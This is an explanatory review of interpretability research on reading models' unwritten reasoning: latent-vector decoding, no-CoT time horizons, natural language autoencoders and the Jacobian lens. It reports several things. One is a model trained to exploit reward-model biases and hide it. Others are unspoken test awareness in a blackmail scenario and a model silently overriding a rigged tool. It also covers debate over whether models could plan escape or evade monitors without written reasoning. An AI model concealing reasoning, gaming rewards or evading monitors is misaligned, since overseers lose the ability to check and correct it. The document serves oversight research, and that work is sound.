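Decoding latent vectors is useful only if the model depends on them, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe first cut the latent phase short by inserting the end marker after zero to five vectors. They compared each answer with the one the model gave after all six. In one problem, the model had to work out how much water a man collects if he fetches 5 pails in the morning and 6 in the afternoon, each holding 5 litres. It answered 85 with zero or one vector, 55 (the correct answer) with two, 165 with three, and 55 again with four or more.

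The latent models generally needed half to two-thirds of their vectors to reach their final answer on arithmetic, but almost none on two sets of logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts about invented categories ("every yimpus is a jompus"), and the model has to work out which category someone belongs to. Coconut answered 98% of the harder set correctly, compared with 74% for the model that wrote out its reasoning, and it usually gave the same answer without any latent vectors.

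This weakens the earlier interpretation of Coconut's developers, who concluded from the probabilities its vectors gave to different categories that the model was searching many paths at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe concede that the model may still do some kind of search when it has all its vectors, but the search isn't needed for the high score. The training may have produced the improvement instead. Even an accurate decoding of the vectors on these puzzles would have explained something the answer didn't depend on.

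### Looking for the expected solution

On arithmetic, where the vectors do matter, Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to each vector, kept the ten highest-scoring tokens, and searched these lists for a complete solution. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and does 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The expected steps for finding her total time are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Starting from the answer, 70, they checked whether 30 and 40 both appeared at earlier positions, then whether 10 and 3 appeared before the 30, and 5 and 8 before the 40. In Coconut's vectors, 30 was the top token at the second position and 40 at the fifth.

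How often this worked depended on what counted as a match:

| Correctly answered problems in which the search found a full solution | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own solution | 54% | 5% |
| Any of several known solutions | 65% | 8% |
| Any known solution, with numbers in the question counted as found | 93% | 71% |
| Best of five solutions taken from other problems, counted the same way | 7% | 2% |

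CODI's figures in the first two rows are low because its vectors generally don't contain the numbers from the question, at least in a form detectable with the lens. The model doesn't need to store them because it can still attend to the question. The last row is the control. If ten tokens per vector were enough to find almost any solution, the search would often have found the wrong ones too.

Some of the failures came from the search rather than the model. In one problem, Coconut added three numbers in a single step where the known solutions used two. In another, it represented 30% as "30", while the expected solution had 30 divided by 100. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore regard their results as a lower bound on how interpretable these models are.

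The results are worse when the model's answer is wrong, which is when an overseer would care most. In those cases, the search found a correct solution only 36% of the time for Coconut and 24% for CODI. The method can look only for solutions that researchers already have, so these figures don't measure how well it decodes mistaken reasoning. A person can sometimes work out the mistake by reading the lists. In one problem, a girl receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends with $100, and the question is how much she started with. Coconut answered $140. The lens showed the correct 60 among the candidates, but it showed 140 more strongly, so the model had apparently added the $40 she received to the $100 instead of subtracting it.

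Longer solutions were also harder to find. For correctly answered problems, Coconut's rate fell from 99% with two steps to 38% with five, and CODI's from 85% to 20%. The five-step figures come from only 13 and 20 problems, but the decline begins well before five steps.

### Patching the vectors

Finding a number with the logit lens doesn't show that the model uses it. Other researchers tested whether it does by patching a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B. They wrote 20 templates for three-step problems and filled them with small numbers to make 1,000 prompts. In one prompt, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then every member recruits 2 people. The intermediate results are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. The lens showed the first intermediate result at the third vector and the second at the fifth.

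The researchers then overwrote these vectors with averages from other prompts. Accuracy fell when those prompts had a different intermediate result, but didn't change when they had the same one, even though their stories and other numbers were different. Overwriting the fifth vector also changed the answer to the one implied by the new number far more often than a random vector did. This is good evidence that the vector carries the number and that the model computes with it.

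The answer still didn't change in most cases, because the original question remained in the prompt and the model could partly work from that. To prevent this, the researchers obscured the numbers in the question by averaging activations over many versions of it. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring only the latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% on the intact question. So the vectors were enough to solve some problems, but much of the model's accuracy depended on more than the vectors.

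A comparison of answering modes gives the same impression. The researchers trained one model to answer directly, after written reasoning, or after latent reasoning, so all three modes had the same training. On grade-school arithmetic, it scored 36.7% when answering directly, 42.1% with written reasoning and 41.6% with latent reasoning. Latent reasoning therefore added only about five percentage points, far less than the gap between CODI and the separately trained direct-answer model in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's study. The models differ, but part of that larger gap probably came from training on worked solutions.

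### Why these models are easy subjects

The logit lens gives a list of single tokens, which suits arithmetic because a small number is usually one token and means the same thing everywhere. No single token can express a plan to change a file only if a test fails. Even within arithmetic, decimals and percentages caused problems, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe had to treat the first non-zero digit token of a longer number as the whole number.

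Taking ten tokens from each of the six vectors also gives only 60 candidates, few enough that the wrong solutions rarely turned up by chance. A latent chain of 1,000 vectors would give 10,000 candidates, and a determined reader could find support in them for many different interpretations. Researchers could keep fewer tokens per vector, but then they would miss more of the real steps.

The most important advantage may be that Coconut and CODI learned latent reasoning as a replacement for written reasoning, so training favored keeping the written steps. Coconut's vectors also come straight from the final layer, where the model normally applies its output matrix. As with the ROT13 model, the result may not carry over to a model that learned to reason this way through reinforcement learning alone.

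Results were less encouraging for another design, which repeats a block of layers many times before each token. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's account of *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, the logit lens showed no structured, step-by-step reasoning in that model, and its output became less meaningful as the depth increased. The lens may have been the wrong tool, or the model may not have reasoned in such steps. The success with Coconut and CODI shows that latent reasoning can be readable, but it is much weaker evidence about whether such reasoning will be readable in a large model trained for general work.

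### Answers settled before the text

Written reasoning can be just as dispensable as Coconut's vectors were on the logic puzzles, as Lanham and colleagues found with school science questions. The share of written steps a model needs varies with the task. On average, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's model that reasoned in words needed 98% of its steps to reach its final answer on arithmetic and 92% on the harder logic puzzles, but only 46% on the easier ones.

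Much of the apparent early commitment in the last figure could come from guessing. The easier puzzles are true-or-false questions, so a model with a default guess would match its own final answer about half the time without any reasoning. The latent models' result is harder to explain by guessing, since a default guess would not get 98% of the harder puzzles right.

When a model does in fact settle on its answer before writing its reasoning, the text is closer to a justification than a record of how the model got there, even if it is translated well. The share of problems where this can happen depends on the model's no-CoT capability, which is how much it can work out without writing.

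### Measuring what a model can do without writing

Testers start with problems for which they know or can estimate how long a person would take. They tell the model to answer immediately and check that it produced no reasoning tokens. They then fit a curve to the results and report the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would take on problems that the model solves half the time.

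One common form of the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success on a problem that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer.

AISI measured this on competition mathematics. According to the system card, the horizon grew more than eightfold in one generation, from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra. AISI notes some chance that contamination, meaning the presence of problems or their answers in the training data, inflated the figure. A model can recall a memorized answer without working it out, and scoring only the final answer doesn't reveal which it did.

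A broader estimate shows how unreliable such numbers can be. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, also from September 2026, used 37 benchmarks, including mathematics, puzzles, coding and monitoring other AI systems. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them. The collection had too few long problems to show where the model starts to fail, and the curve came out almost flat. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fit gave h = 150 minutes and b = 0.28. Put into the formula, these values imply 80% success on one-minute problems and an implausible 40% on ten-hour problems, all without any written work.

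The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with problems of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail every one. The horizon fell to about 19 minutes, with a 95% range of 8 minutes to an hour. With only three imaginary benchmarks, of 4, 8 and 16 hours, the horizon was 43 minutes, with a range of 10 minutes to 5 hours. When they instead removed the benchmarks on which Astra's performance hardly varied, the horizon was about 9 minutes. Their overall guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

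One reader objected that the assumed failures come from outside the data and change the result. The researchers replied that a flat curve isn't informative either, and that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles, so it would very probably fail on problems lasting days. That reply is reasonable, but it justifies an upper limit better than it justifies any particular number, because the number depends on how many assumed failures the researchers add.

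The competition mathematics benchmark in this collection avoids the problem because Astra solved 77% of it, leaving enough failures to fit a curve. Astra's horizon on this benchmark was about 24 minutes, with a range of 17 to 41. This agrees well with AISI's 30.9, although contamination could have affected both figures.

Other tasks gave very different results. Among the 16 benchmarks with a usable curve, the horizon ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for judging an AI agent's behaviour from its actions. The middle values were two to three minutes. The horizon is also much shorter at higher reliability. On the curve with a 50% horizon of 19 minutes, the 80% horizon is only a minute and a half. "Half an hour" is therefore a fair estimate for Astra's unwritten mathematics at 50% reliability, but it generalises poorly to the rest of its unwritten reasoning.

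Even so, some of the unwritten work clearly involves several dependent steps. Astra answered every question correctly in a test that requires up to ten lookups, each using the result of the one before. Adding 500 counting tokens to the prompt also raised its score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. These tokens are only numbers in order, so they contain no reasoning to decode. They can't pass results back to the bottom of the stack as written reasoning does, but they give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel.

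### How much an overseer loses

Readers disagree about what the mathematics results imply for oversight. In the discussion below the September estimate, one reader argued that even four minutes of human thought is enough to consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions might help. An agent on a long task, the reader added, could think for that long repeatedly. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too little for real long-term planning or for evading good monitors, provided that the developers are competent and the model hasn't deliberately underperformed on the test.

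Repetition helps a model less than the first argument suggests, because the limit on dependent operations in a single pass still applies at every token. A model therefore can't extend a plan indefinitely without writing. It has to work the plan out again each time or leave some of it in its text or actions, where a monitor might notice it. But a simple plan may not need extending, and working it out again takes very little computation.

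OpenAI's findings are consistent with this. It saw no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and concluded that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, a task beyond Astra's no-CoT capability should still leave readable evidence. But that capability changes with each model, and in mathematics it changed a lot between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. AISI didn't test whether Astra evades monitors and makes no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

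Researchers also disagree about how alarming the change is. In TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, called Astra's apparent ability to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head" extremely concerning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that he wanted to keep "confused reporting" from setting off a race toward models that can't be monitored. TNW also mentions reports, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed, that the company may have deliberately limited visibility into the model's outputs to improve its capabilities.

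The cause matters for decoding. If Astra is an ordinary transformer that does more in each pass, its unwritten reasoning has a fixed maximum length, and researchers can at least apply tools such as the logit lens to it. If a model can pass vectors from step to step, its unwritten reasoning can be as long as its developers allow.

In either case, the remaining evidence is in the activations. Brauer and colleagues recovered the numbers DeepSeek V3 was using while it processed meaningless filler, but the problems it was solving had only a few intermediate values, each a number or a familiar name. A competition problem that takes a strong student half an hour may involve algebraic expressions, cases and abandoned attempts, few of which fit in one token. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper on monitorability and now works at OpenAI, wrote after Astra's release that chain-of-thought monitoring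 "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack. OpenAI says the results highlight the need for ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

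## Translating internal activations into plain language

The logit lens can recover some of the reasoning that a model doesn't write down, but only as single tokens and mostly from later layers. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that address these limits. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in several short passages of English. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, still lists single tokens but works in earlier layers. Both methods show what a model represents at one point in its computation, rather than tracing a circuit. That information helps someone decode the model's reasoning and can also suggest which circuit to look for.

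### Learning to describe an activation

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues start with two copies of the model they want to read. The first copy, the verbaliser, takes in an activation as if it were a word in its prompt and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, gets only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error:

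loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the verbaliser's description of it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt to rebuild it. The reconstructor learns by ordinary supervised training. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure quality by the fraction of variance explained:

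FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. In some early experiments the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved, so the two copies had in effect developed a code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a snippet of text. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, they penalised the verbaliser for drifting away from readable text. They then checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly each time, and the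 drop didn't grow during training.

For Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips (576 chip-hours) and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. A developer may not have to repeat this training for every version of a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned versions of four models, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest.

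Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 5,000-token chain of thought would take 2.5 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, so the reader has to choose which tokens to describe. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried averaging the activations over a window of tokens and describing the average. This helped reveal when a model had made up a fact, because the relevant signal was present throughout the invented passage, but it made a secret word harder to find, because that signal was concentrated at the start of the model's response.

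### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model reads that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one transcript of this test, the model did not attempt blackmail, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. However, a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

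The researchers measured this more widely by describing the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counting the transcript as "aware" if any description referred to a test. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it was being tested.

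Nobody can directly observe the model's awareness of being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect it. They pushed the activations toward or away from a direction associated with being tested, and measured awareness rose or fell as expected. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

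This is fairly good evidence that NLAs detect something related to test awareness, but the percentages mean little. With 50 descriptions per transcript, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would be enough to flag about 5% of transcripts. The method also misses cases. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than simply reading the model's text did, because 50 random tokens seldom included the short passage where the model voiced its suspicion. Even descriptions of the tokens next to that passage didn't mention it.

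In a separate exercise, researchers tested whether NLAs help AI agents find the hidden cause of a model's behavior. They gave the agents a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had trained to exploit, and hide that it was exploiting, the known biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Agents with an NLA could identify the root cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But the NLA didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual biases.

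### Editing a description to test causation

A description may be accurate about something the model doesn't use. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor then turned both versions into activations, and the researchers took the difference:

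Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

Using the difference should cancel some of the errors that the two reconstructions share. The researchers scaled Δ and added it to the model's activation at the end of the first line. When the scale was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

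A second experiment avoids the problem that Δ might simply make the word "mouse" more likely wherever it is added. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference at a single token in the prompt. This produced odd answers much more often than adding a random vector did. Since the edit didn't mention any particular number, it must have changed something that the model uses to choose its answer. However, changing the size of the reward altered the model's behaviour considerably, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

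### The Jacobian lens

Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian lens converts an intermediate activation into the form of a final one before applying the model's output matrix. A Jacobian is a matrix of rates, and here each entry gives how much one number in the final activation would change if one number in the intermediate activation changed slightly. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average this matrix for each layer:

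J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and token position t, and h(final, t′) is the final activation at position t′. The average covers every starting position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. To read an activation h, the researchers calculate

scores = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

where W is the output matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that this activation tends, on average, to make the model write. Replacing J(ℓ) with the identity matrix, which changes nothing, gives the logit lens.

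The J-lens also takes later words into account. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, by an outside researcher who had replicated some of the paper's results, explains this advantage over the logit lens with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model recalls "basketball" at the token "Jordan", where it would be an unlikely next word. Versions of the J-lens that consider only the current position score only slightly better than the logit lens.

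Averaging over prompts removes effects that are specific to one context, but it probably also hides some concepts whose effects vary between contexts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian et al., 2026) shows that the method favours "coherent" features. Roughly, a feature is coherent if a small change to it grows as it passes through the network and has a similar effect in different contexts.

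The tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's final output, is a poor substitute. In one question, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" only in later layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. (In this study, layer numbers are percentages of the way through the model.)

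The J-lens takes little compute to set up. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough to beat the other two lenses. The outside reviewer used 25 prompts for a 27-billion-parameter model. For a 397-billion-parameter model, the calculation took about an hour with four prompts on eight H200 chips. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* provides a lens for a model with about 950 billion parameters. Using the lens takes one matrix multiplication per layer, plus the normal output step. According to *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis*, monitoring a small set of words while the model generates text takes almost no extra compute. The method may not work as well on very small models, since *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the results on GPT-2.

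### Reading one hidden step

A model has to identify the spider before it can complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", but "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A reader looking through the middle layers with the J-lens would find "spider" among the top tokens.

The researchers then tested whether the model uses the "spider" representation to produce its answer. Each token has its own J-lens direction at each layer, so they measured how strongly the activation pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". On 50 two-step questions, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

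The swap could have worked only because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8". Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared it with swapping the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. The lens can also show longer chains. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answered 49, and 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's ranking at successively later layers.

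A researcher could look for the spider step by using an NLA to describe the activations at the last few tokens of the prompt and checking which ideas recur. If "spider" recurred, the researcher could change it to "ant" in one description, rebuild activations from the original and edited descriptions, and add the difference to the model's activation, as in the rabbit experiment. An answer of "6" would confirm the step. An NLA takes far more computing than the J-lens, but its descriptions can show how concepts are related. The J-lens might list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing whether the model is counting the spider's legs or comparing the spider with something else that has eight.

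Neither method shows how the model got from "webs" to "spider", though either can show a researcher where to start. In another test, Opus 4.6 called a tool rigged to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph confirmed this, showing that a feature for "ends in 91" outcompeted one for "ends in 92".

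### The R-lens and the J++ lens

J-lens readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the network. Either these layers contain little that words could express, or the J-lens misses what is there. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* provides evidence that the J-lens misses it. The R-lens uses the same average but treats some of the nonlinear parts of the network as constant when calculating the rates, which reduces the errors that build up over many layers. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens found "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens found it only at layer 14. Removing the R-lens direction for an intermediate concept also usually reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction, so the early readings were not just associations that had no effect on the model's answers. The R-lens showed no improvement over the J-lens in the smallest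 models tested.

The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, announced that October, addresses another source of noise. Some token positions give very noisy rates, and the J-lens weights all positions equally. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines them with learned weights:

J⁺⁺(ℓ) = Σ w(c) · J(ℓ, c)

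J(ℓ, c) is the Jacobian for cluster c, and w(c) is its weight. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The new lens also uses the R-lens calculation and filters out meaningless tokens. It is still one matrix per layer, so applying it takes no more compute. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report, as a preliminary result, that it reveals intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens.

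### Fluent descriptions that are false

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training. Broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this is a weak test of any single claim.

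Bazzani and Mossing reduced the errors by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, as judged by another model. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge could also only check claims about the text. An overseer mostly cares about claims about the model's reasoning, and there is usually nothing to check those against.

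*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related objection. Training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, and a description can do that without explaining anything. A chain of thought has the same weakness when training rewards only the final answer. Editing experiments partly address this objection, but only for the claims that researchers edit.

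An NLA may also just restate the transcript, since an activation contains a lot of information about the preceding text. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitor that reads activations can outperform a transcript monitor only if the activations contain something the transcript doesn't. One way to test whether an NLA does more than restate the transcript is to keep a fact out of it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word but never write it. The NLAs, which had not been trained on these versions of the models, named the word at 14% to 27% of token positions. But the transcripts contained hints, so a good guesser could have found some of the words without the activations.

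The strongest evidence that activations add information beyond the text comes from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Bazzani and Mossing asked the model to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and a writer's native language. For almost every wording of these questions, it was more accurate with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so translating a weaker model's activations may add little when a stronger model is available to read the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a finding that NLAs were no better than the transcript for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

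The J-lens also makes errors. One reader tested it on a model trained to follow hints without admitting that it does, and reported the results in the discussion below the review. The lens produced no false signs of concealment on control inputs. It scored 0.746 at detecting the behaviour, compared with 0.690 for a simple method based on word frequencies, but this margin was smaller than the reader had required in advance.

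### Choosing a layer and finding the words

An NLA usually reads one layer, and which layer it reads can determine what it finds. In the hidden-cause exercise, NLAs that read a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. Bazzani and Mossing built a version that takes activations from 28 layers at once, which made it better at finding concepts that were clearest in early layers. Researchers can also train linear probes to find the layer where a known concept first becomes detectable and compare it with the layer where the tool finds that concept, as the R-lens developers did.

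The J-lens also works poorly for concepts that have no single-token name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to score whole phrases against an activation, and tests the scores by swapping in a different activation and checking that the ranking changes. An NLA can write whole sentences, but it may be unable to express some information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger that it can't describe but mechanistic techniques can detect. Comparing the NLA's descriptions with results from probes or sparse autoencoders could expose some of these gaps.

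Some computations may not appear in the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 continue a passage with lines of a fixed width. The model broke the lines at about the right length, but no character counts appeared in the lens. When they asked it for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and changing those numbers changed the answer. A harmful behaviour that training has made as automatic as this line-breaking might also be missing from the lens, so Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the J-lens is sufficient for monitoring.

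### Training against the reader

Suppose a developer penalised a model whenever an NLA or J-lens showed signs of deception. The model could avoid the penalty by becoming honest, or by representing deception in a form that the tool doesn't detect. The tool's output would look equally reassuring in both cases.

Neither Anthropic study trained a model in this way, but Gurnee and colleagues show that instructions and training can both change what the lens displays. When they told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" rose to the top of the lens's output. Telling models to ignore a concept made it appear much less often than telling them to think about it, but more often than giving no instruction. So models have partial control over what the lens shows.

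In another experiment, researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" then became more prominent in the lens even when nobody interrupted, and the model's average dishonesty score on one benchmark fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for these words raised the score to 0.22, so the words reflected a real change in how the model decided what to do. On a second benchmark, removing the directions reversed only part of the improvement.

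The same check would help after any training that makes a reader's output look better. If removing the reassuring concepts doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may have learned only to display them. Developers could also keep one reader out of training and use it only for testing.

### Encoded and latent reasoning remain untested

No published study appears to have tested either method directly on encoded reasoning or on a latent reasoning model such as Coconut. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) applies the J-lens to chains of thought, but its purpose is to detect when the text doesn't match the computation.

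The closest test of whether an NLA can decode encoded reasoning uses reasoning that the model never writes down. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B answer competition mathematics problems with just a number, and used an NLA to describe its activation at the last token before the answer. A judge then checked whether the description mentioned a plausible technique, such as "using Vieta's formula". Scores rose early in the NLA's training and then fell, even as reconstruction kept improving, possibly because other information was more useful for rebuilding the activation. Even a high score would be weak evidence that the descriptions reveal the model's reasoning, because an NLA could identify the problem and name a plausible technique that the model hadn't used.

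The J-lens experiment most relevant to encoded reasoning suppressed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. This made Sonnet 4.5 much worse at decoding a Caesar cipher, a shift cipher like ROT13. The model evidently needs some of these directions to decode the text, but the experiment doesn't show that a person could use them to read a chain of thought written in code.

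Fang and Marks's ROT13 model would be good for a direct test, because its original English reasoning is available for comparison. A J-lens would need only a few prompts. Low-rank fine-tuning changed the model relatively little, so an NLA trained on the original model might work without retraining.

Latent reasoning would be a harder test. *J-CoT* (2026) builds a latent reasoning channel from J-lens directions, so the reasoning fits the lens by design. It therefore doesn't test whether the lens can read a model that developed its own representations. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* warns that extensive training in latent reasoning could move a model's representations away from directions that correspond to human language, and methods that translate activations into words might then stop working.

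## Comparing the effort the two tasks take

Reading a simple cipher takes far less work than tracing a circuit. It is much less clear whether the same is true of compressed text or latent vectors. The effort needed to decode these is mostly unknown, and the existing measurements come mainly from models that researchers trained to reason in a recoverable form.

### The five measures side by side

In the table, "measured" means that researchers carried out the procedure and counted the result. "Estimated" covers calculations, extrapolations and researchers' impressions of how long something took. "Unknown" means that nobody appears to have published a usable figure.

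| | Tracing a circuit | Reading a simple cipher | Reading compressed text | Reading latent vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up cost | 210 H100-hours for a 2-billion-parameter model, 3,844 for 9 billion (estimated) | 25 shifts to try, or a logit lens that needs no training (estimated) | At least 19,000 words of transcript for a random 10,000-word code (estimated); analysts' hours unknown | A search program for arithmetic (measured); unknown for other reasoning |
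| Cost per case | Seconds to two minutes of computing, plus $0.05–0.60 for automatic labels (measured) | 1.5% of a forward pass per token, plus a rewrite by a small model (estimated) | Unknown | Six readouts, plus three altered prompts per candidate step (measured) |
| Human time | One to two hours per graph by hand (estimated) | Almost none (estimated) | Unknown | Almost none for arithmetic (estimated); unknown for other reasoning |
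| Share of cases covered | About a quarter of prompts (estimated); 97 of 100 questions about capitals (measured) | All of the text with the key (estimated); unknown with the lens | Most of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning (estimated) | 67–93% of correct answers for the best model (measured) |
| Cost of checking | An intervention for each claimed link (hours unknown) | Seconds, by trying the key on new text (estimated) | Unknown | Part of the search (measured); tests of causal use are extra (unknown) |

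Finding circuits takes less effort than it would have in 2025, because language models can now label the graphs. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, describe each feature from five pieces of text that activate it and then group the descriptions. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585. They estimate that the same job takes a researcher one to two hours by hand, which assumes the researcher is experienced. The forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes annotating activations by hand "over several days" before finding a better approach.

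The automatic labels are at least coherent. Patel and colleagues showed a language model the description of a group beside ten feature descriptions, one of which belonged to the group. The model picked the right one 67% of the time for groups that people had made and 81% to 93% of the time for the automatic groups, compared with 22% for random ones. But a coherent label can be wrong about what the feature does in the model. The labeling program doesn't use information about where each feature sits in the network or which features influence which. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show structure that earlier researchers had found. Most of the work of naming features therefore now takes little effort, but checking whether the names are right still takes a lot.

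The figures for latent vectors come from a method that doesn't require the solution in advance. In the crossword problem from earlier, one of Coconut's vectors showed 30 as its top number. Dilgren and Wiegreffe look for numbers in the question, or from earlier steps, that could produce it, such as 10 × 3. They change one of those numbers in the question and run the model again. If the 10 becomes a 12, the same vector should show 36. They try three such changes for each candidate step, and accept a solution only if every step passes.

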